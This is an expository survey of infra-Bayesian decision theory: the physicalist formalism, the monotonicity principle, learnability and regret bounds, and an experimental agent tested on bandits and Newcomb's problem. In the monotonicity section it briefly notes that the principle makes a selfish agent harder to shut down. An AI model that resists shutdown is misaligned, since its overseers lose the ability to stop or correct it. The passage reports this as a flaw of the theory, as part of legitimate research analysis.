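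Kosoy and Appel add a restriction to C_π. If someone simulates the agent with false memories, the agent should not treat what the simulation does as its own choice, because an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. G therefore has to follow π on a history only if the universe also ran the earlier parts of that history, with the actions that G chose. Any computer the agent used must also have given correct results. Sleep doesn't break this continuity, since the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative.

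One check on infra-Bayesian physicalism is to translate ordinary beliefs about histories into physicalist ones. The translation preserves every policy's expected loss if the belief function is causal, but may change it if the belief function is only pseudocausal. For example, if Omega makes its prediction by simulating a selfish agent, the agent counts what happens in the simulation as its own experience.

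### Copies

The theory has no notion of how many copies of an agent see the same thing. For a physicalist agent, the universe either runs G on a given history or does not. Kosoy defends this with a series of cases. Two servers in separate rooms that run the same program look like two copies. It is less clear that there are two copies when the servers stand side by side, or when a single machine performs every step twice to catch errors.

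Copies that see different things do count separately. If an agent without memory can only see a red room or a green one, the universe may run G on red, on green, on both, or on neither. Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss function takes its value from the best-off copy. If a copy's history ends early, as when it dies, the function assigns it the loss of the worst possible continuation.

### The monotonicity principle

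In the 2021 theory, an agent can be certain that a program runs but never that it doesn't. With the screen off, the bridge transform allows both the triples (0, {0, 1}, 0) and (0, {0}, 0), so the program may still be running. In general, the transform allows α to shrink in any triple, so additional programs may always be running.

The agent plans for the worst case, so it cannot usefully prefer that a program not run. Suppose running some program causes a loss of 1. If the agent doesn't start the program, the worst case is that it runs somewhere else, so the loss is 1 either way. Kosoy and Appel therefore adopt the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never increase the loss. Dropping this requirement would not change the agent's choices, because the agent would act as if each situation had the highest loss of any situation in which at least the same computations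 run.

For the agent with two rooms, running on neither input must be the worst case and running on both the best. More generally, the principle implies that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome and that adding a separate world is never bad, however much its inhabitants suffer. Kosoy and Appel note that the principle also makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

They accept this because they want added detail to narrow the agent's uncertainty, never to contradict what it had concluded. A description in terms of atoms may reveal computations that a description in terms of tennis balls missed, and there may always be a finer level, so a coarse description must leave open that more computations are running. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) has to study the highest probability that the universe does not run the agent on a given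 history, because the highest probability that it does is consequently always 1.

People clearly think some lives and worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, in rough order of plausibility: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, an apparent wish not to exist may reflect a belief that death is not the end, or we should accept the monotonicity principle. They also argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would usually do nearly what the user wanted, and would err mainly when the only alternative to destroying everything was worse. Reviewing the post later, Kosoy called monotonicity the strongest objection to it and said every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

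*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the problem comes from worst-case reasoning rather than from physicalism. Suppose that each further torture of an identical copy of a person adds less badness than the last. An agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. In the worst case, unobserved parts of the universe already contain vast numbers of copies of the torture but none of the ice cream. One more torture then adds almost no badness, so the agent accepts the trade.

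Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. That seems right as a defence of infra-Bayesianism in general, since an ordinary hypothesis can put a limit on hidden suffering just as it can on the probability of a stroke. The reply doesn't defend the 2021 version of physicalism, because no hypothesis in that version can express such a limit.

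Another critic objected that the bridge transform detects which outputs the universe contains information about, not which programs it runs. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a formal system while another searches for a proof that there is none. If one of them is bound to succeed, running either reveals the output of both. Kosoy accepts treating programs with equivalent outputs as the same. The critic also raised a harder case, a simulated person who screams if and only if the search finds a contradiction. Kosoy answered that simulating a person involves many other outputs, which the search alone does not determine. The search alone therefore does not count as simulating the person, but "running" a program still has a broader meaning here than it does for a computer.

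### Removing monotonicity

The same critic doubted that a small repair could remove monotonicity. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whose mathematics is by Kosoy, removes it by changing what counts as a hypothesis. A hypothesis is now a set of contributions over pairs (y, α), with y always in α. Changing the outputs in any member of this set and deleting contradictions, as in steps 1 and 2, must give another member. An agent therefore cannot be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it, but it can be sure that a program does not run.

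To build such hypotheses from physics, the post introduces a conservative bridge transform. It keeps the members of the original transform in which as little as possible runs, then adds whatever the new condition, convexity and closure require. With the screen off, the only remaining triples leave both outputs open, so the agent is certain that the program does not run. The agent can now prefer that the program not run, and a selfish agent no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

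The drawback is that narrowing a hypothesis can add possibilities. Suppose the screen is off and the agent learns that the output is 1. Changing the output to 0 would now contradict its hypothesis, so it concludes that the program runs, which it had previously ruled out. The original transform allowed for both cases from the start. This is less strange than it looks if the agent is part of the universe, because its memory is then a physical record of the output. Kosoy and Appel made a similar point in 2021, when they asked whether there is an objective fact about which computations run. But the hypothesis in the example does not include the agent's memory, so the property is still lost.

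The 2025 post describes monotonicity as resolved and the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents as the largest remaining gap. Kosoy expects the old asymmetry to persist in such a theory, because an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that it is not.

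## What an agent can learn from its observations

Infra-Bayesianism has a learning theory for agents that act and observe in turn. One obstacle is that an agent can start out too ignorant to learn anything.

### Belief inertia

The Bayesian coin-watcher gave the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Its prior belongs to a family whose forecasts are

(h + a)/(n + a + b)

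where a and b are positive numbers that act like heads and tails the agent has already seen. Suppose an agent with no opinion about the coin keeps the whole family and conditions every member on the flips. After 90 heads in 100 flips, the prior with a = b = 1 forecasts 91/102, or about 0.89. But the prior with a = 1 and b = 10,000 forecasts about 0.01, and the one with a = 10,000 and b = 1 forecasts about 0.999. Other members come even closer to 0 and 1, so the forecasts cover the same range as before the first flip. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Each member of the set learns, but the set as a whole does not.

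The agent could exclude the priors that observations barely change, but it would then be deciding in advance how fast to learn. For example, if it keeps only the priors with a + b = 2, its forecasts after the same flips lie between 90/102 and 92/102.

The raw update records how well each member predicted the flips, but this alone does not give the agent a reason to learn. Suppose the agent guesses every flip, and its only hypothesis is that the coin has some constant bias from 0 to 1. If it alternates between "heads" and "tails", it is right half the time on average, whatever the bias. No policy can guarantee more, because the bias may be 1/2. Guessing the side that has come up more often would do much better if the bias were 0.9, but it guarantees no more than alternating does, so a maximin agent has no reason to prefer it.

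Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem with a prior over many partial hypotheses. Suppose ten hypotheses, each with weight 1/10, put the chance of heads between 0 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. Within its range, the chance may change from flip to flip. An agent that alternates its guesses is right only 45% of the time in the worst case under each hypothesis, because the chance of heads may be at the bottom of the range whenever it guesses heads and at the top whenever it guesses tails. An agent that guesses whichever side has come up more often is right, in the long run, at least 90% of the time under the two outermost hypotheses, and at least 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% under each successive pair toward the middle. These worst-case rates average 70%, compared with 45% for alternating, so the agent now strictly prefers to learn.

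Partial hypotheses can also cover patterns that no fixed bias describes. The coin with doubling runs, which kept misleading the Bayesian coin-watcher, switches between heads and tails at most log₂ n times in its first n flips. The distributions that assign probability 1 to staying within this limit form a credal set, which doesn't specify when the switches happen. An agent that knows only this limit can guess that each flip will repeat the last one, and it will be wrong at most ten times in the first 1,000 flips, once at the start and at most nine times at a switch.

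### Regret against a partial hypothesis

To say that an agent has learned a hypothesis, we need a benchmark. In Gelb's series, a hypothesis Λ assigns each policy π a credal set Λ(π) over histories, and the agent wants a low loss L. The regret of π is

Reg(π, Λ) = E_Λ(π)[L] − min over π′ of E_Λ(π′)[L]

where E is the highest expected loss over the credal set. Regret therefore compares the agent's worst case with the best worst case available to someone who knew Λ, but not which of its members was true. If the chance of heads is always between 0.7 and 0.9, such a person would always guess "heads" and be wrong at most 30% of the time. An agent that is wrong 32% of the time in its worst case has a regret of 0.02.

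A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret against every hypothesis in the class tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. This means a patient enough agent can do almost as well as if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. For example, the hypotheses "heads has a chance of 0.7 to 0.9" and "heads has a chance of 0.1 to 0.3" form a learnable class. An agent that predicts whichever side has come up more often soon settles on the right one, and its early mistakes matter less the more patient it is.

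A class of only two hypotheses can be unlearnable. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors, which then locks behind it. Every later step is worth at least 0.8 behind one door and 0 behind the other. Under the first hypothesis the left door is the good one, and under the second the right door is. Whichever door a policy picks, its regret is about 0.8 under one of the hypotheses, however patient the agent is, because it cannot go back.

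If a class is learnable, the agent does not need a special algorithm to learn it. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra* proves that for a countable learnable class and any prior that gives every hypothesis a positive weight, the policies that are optimal for the prior learn the whole class. To see why, let ζ_i be the weight of hypothesis Λ_i, let π* be optimal for the prior, and let π be a policy from a family that learns the class. Since the subtracted term in the regret is the same for every policy, π* also has the lowest average regret, and so

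ζ_j·Reg(π*, Λ_j) ≤ Σ_i ζ_i·Reg(π*, Λ_i) ≤ Σ_i ζ_i·Reg(π, Λ_i)

The last sum tends to 0 because finitely many hypotheses carry almost all the weight and the regret against each of them becomes small. The remaining hypotheses add little, since no regret exceeds 1. Dividing by ζ_j shows that the regret of π* against Λ_j also tends to 0. This convergence may be slow, because a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 can have a regret 1,000 times the average.

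One reader of Gelb's series found it strange that this definition averages over hypotheses with a prior when the regret against each hypothesis is a worst case. Kosoy answered that average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in learning theory, and that her papers bound the regret against every hypothesis in a class, so they need no prior. A prior is useful when the class has no limit on complexity, because complex hypotheses take longer to learn and no single bound covers them all. The prior gives less weight to the regret against complex hypotheses.

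Another reader had expected credal sets to play a different role and proposed an alternative definition. Kosoy objected that it did not address non-realizability, and the reader agreed. Any such definition should be judged by what it requires the agent to know. If regret compared the agent with the best policy for the true environment, the agent would have to learn an environment that may be too complex for it to describe, whereas regret against a set only requires the set to contain that environment.

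I think this weakens realizability rather than removing it. Some hypothesis in the class must still be true, and the guarantee is only as good as that hypothesis's worst case. A hypothesis of total uncertainty is always true but guarantees nothing. The ten ranges above do not help with the coin whose runs double in length, because its chance of heads is always 0 or 1 and no single range contains both.

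### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability in this sense sets no limit on how long learning takes. Kosoy derives such limits in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* for problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions, which the agent does not know. In every round, nature may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its pick may depend on all earlier rounds. Regret after N rounds is N times the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm, minus the lowest expected total reward that the agent can receive under nature's picks.

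In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the durations of a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, on separate roads. Their expected total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two roads can change for any reason, including the light settings. The expected traffic on a third road is also constant. Each hypothesis specifies these two expected values but allows any split, and the algorithm tries to keep waiting times short for the worst split.

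Kosoy's learning algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It selects the one that allows the highest worst-case reward, and repeats the arm that is best under that hypothesis until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set. The algorithm is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about which outcomes will occur under it. If the outcomes stay consistent with the selected hypothesis, the agent receives at least that worst-case reward, even if the hypothesis is false.

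Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√N + D_Z²·C

Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes on an arm's outcome, and C is the range of rewards. R and S describe the geometry of the problem, and S is small when a credal set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes at a shallow angle. With 100 times as many rounds, the main term is about ten times as large, so the average shortfall per round drops to about a tenth. The number of arms does not appear in the bound and may be infinite. If there is a gap, regret grows only with the logarithm of N. A gap roughly means that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse arm, that arm's outcomes clearly distinguish the false hypothesis from the true one.

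The key condition is that each credal set must come from equations about the expected outcome, such as "the expected number of trips is 0.6". Inequalities do not qualify, so the bound does not cover a hypothesis that only puts the expected reward between 0.3 and 0.6. Kosoy shows that this condition is hard to drop. In a family of D-dimensional problems whose credal sets approach single inequalities, every algorithm has a regret that grows at least as fast as

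N^((D − 3)/(D − 1))

This is √N for D = 5 but N^0.9 for D = 21. No exponent below 1 works for every dimension, even though each hypothesis has only about D parameters.

### A general test for learnability

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, covers a much wider range of problems. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each decision a, which may be a whole policy for a multi-step episode. Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^p, for some p below 1, against every hypothesis in the class.

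Their test uses a number called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Let B be a forecast that gives each decision a single distribution over outcomes. Let V_M be the best worst-case reward under M, and r_B(a) the expected reward of a under B. For a small tolerance ε, the coefficient is

max over B, min over p, max over μ of E[ V_M − r_B(a) ], subject to E[ D²(B(a), M(a)) ] ≤ ε²

The agent draws its decision a from the distribution p, and μ gives the hypotheses weights that total at most 1. The expectations are sums weighted by p and μ. D measures how far the forecast is from the nearest member of the hypothesis's credal set. If the coefficient stays large as ε shrinks, a hypothesis can predict much more reward than the agent is getting, even though the agent's observations are only weak evidence against it.

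The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent can make forecasts whose total error grows more slowly than T. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. The exact speed of learning is less certain. When the coefficient is proportional to √ε, the upper bound is T^(3/4) and the lower bound is T^(1/2), ignoring forecasting errors. *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, which announced the results, describes the bounds as not quite as tight as those for ordinary hypotheses.

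The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor makes money when the market's forecast falls outside that hypothesis's credal sets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can end up with more than that total, the total squared error relative to a true hypothesis stays bounded. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the limit is ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12, however many rounds there are.

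The market also needs a pessimist, who profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. Suppose an arm's reward is at least 0.7 under a true hypothesis, the arm always gives 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to correct, but the agent expects 0.1 too much in every round. With a single distribution in place of each credal set, a forecast that agreed with the true hypothesis could not be too optimistic in this way.

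Appel and Kosoy apply the method to episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, where nature picks each transition from a credal set. Their regret bound is of order H·√(S³·A·T), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound, which required a weaker assumption about the size of the rewards, grew with T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the maximin value because regret against a more ambitious benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, can grow exponentially with episode length.

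The agent can still benefit when nature is not hostile. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and if the agent has low regret against all of them, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest guarantee that any of them offers. The main limitation is that the algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient. Kosoy's earlier bandit analysis did not consider computing time.

### Learning without probabilities

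A simpler setting removes probabilities altogether. In Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a hypothesis maps each situation to a set of possible labels. For example, the laws of physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but the driver decides among the remaining positions. The learner also predicts a set. Its prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and includes no label that the true hypothesis rules out:

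observed label ∈ prediction ⊆ labels the true hypothesis allows

A learner is overconfident if its prediction leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if it includes a label that cannot occur. Kosoy proves that for a finite set of labels, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays bounded as N grows, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses. The √N case does not occur in ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis allows only one label per situation.

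A small example shows where the √N comes from. The labels are 0 and 1. Under each hypothesis, only 1 is possible in one special situation, and both labels are possible in every other. Suppose nature shows the learner n situations, up to n times each, and the label is 1 as long as the learner predicts {0, 1}. A learner that never changes this prediction for a situation makes n underconfident mistakes if that situation is the special one. If it switches to {1}, nature can answer with 0, which makes the prediction an overconfident mistake but only shows that this situation is not special. Nature can do this for all but one situation, so it can force at least n − 1 mistakes in n² rounds.

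If a class contains every function from the whole numbers to {0, 1}, a learner can in the worst case make a mistake in every round, because past labels give no information about new situations. With a class of k hypotheses, a learner never has to make more than k − 1 mistakes. All these results assume that some hypothesis in the class allows every label that occurs. Kosoy reports that preliminary attempts to drop this assumption suggest that the classical methods do not carry over.

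### The first working agent

The agent built by Aryal and colleagues does not use these algorithms. Besides storing only the extreme minimal points of a belief, it reduces the history of levers that pay 1 or 0 to two counts per lever, the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. If a point mixes reward probabilities p_i with weights c_i, it gives the recorded results a probability of

Σ_i c_i·p_i^R·(1 − p_i)^(N − R)

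With equal weights on reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, observing one reward raises the predicted probability of a reward on the next pull from 0.5 to (0.3² + 0.7²)/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.58. At each step, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list and follows the policy with the highest one.

The first test compared an infra-Bayesian agent whose belief had only one member with an ordinary Bayesian agent that had the same prior. On four pairs of levers, with matching random seeds, the two agents made the same choices and had exactly the same regret. This is a check on the code, because with one member there is no worst case to select.

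In the test with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for lever 2, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2. Compared with pulling the better lever, it loses at most 0.3 per pull, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2. A Bayesian agent that is certain lever 1 is better can lose 0.5 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior also pulls lever 2, so it does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

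The version of Newcomb's problem in the paper has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box, and α the predictor's accuracy. The predictor expects the agent to take one box with probability

q = p·(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The closed box is worth 10q on average, and taking both boxes adds $1 with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is therefore

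10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p·(20α − 11)

This increases with p exactly when α is above 0.55. Above that accuracy the agent should always take one box, and below it the agent should always take both. Aryal and colleagues' agent did this. With the usual $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold would be 0.5005.

The agent had nothing to learn in this test, because its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The model also left no uncertainty about the prediction without a probability, so worst-case reasoning played no part. Any planner that evaluated whole policies with the same formula would have made the same choice. The test shows that the program can represent an environment that depends on the agent's policy, but not that the agent could discover such an environment from experience.

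The levers that may hide a disaster are the only test in which the agent learns despite unweighted uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues compared it with greedy Bayesian agents, which always take the action with the highest expected reward, and with agents that use Thompson sampling, which draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
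|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, correct prior | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior of 1% risky | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, correct prior | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

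The regret figures imply that each pull of the dangerous lever has a 1% chance of reducing the reward by 1,000. Its expected reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other lever's 0.3. In a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the dangerous lever once, learned which lever gave rewards more often, and then avoided that lever. It did the same in safe worlds, where this was a mistake. It could not discover the mistake because the lever that gives rewards less often is never dangerous, so pulling it gives no evidence about the other one.

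A greedy Bayesian agent initially chooses the dangerous lever only if its prior gives risky worlds a probability below 4%. If that probability is w, the lever that gives a reward more often has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10w, which exceeds 0.3 only when w is below 0.04. A Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 5% would therefore have avoided the dangerous lever too, at least at first. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its designer does not have to decide whether the probability is above or below 4%.

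Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret remains linear, growing in proportion to the number of pulls. This does not contradict the learning theory, because they measure regret against someone who knows the true world. Appel and Kosoy instead use the best guarantee available to someone who knows which lever pays more often but not whether the world is safe. That guarantee is 0.3 per pull, from the poorer lever, and the agent soon achieves it, so by this benchmark it has almost nothing left to learn.

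The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, finitely many outcomes and tasks with no state that changes between steps. A more serious limitation is that the experiments do not test non-realizability, the problem infra-Bayesianism was designed for. A simple Bayesian hypothesis could always describe the levers' behavior exactly, and the agent knew the rules of Newcomb's problem. Testing non-realizability would require an environment that neither agent could describe in full, but about which the infra-Bayesian agent had a true and useful partial hypothesis.
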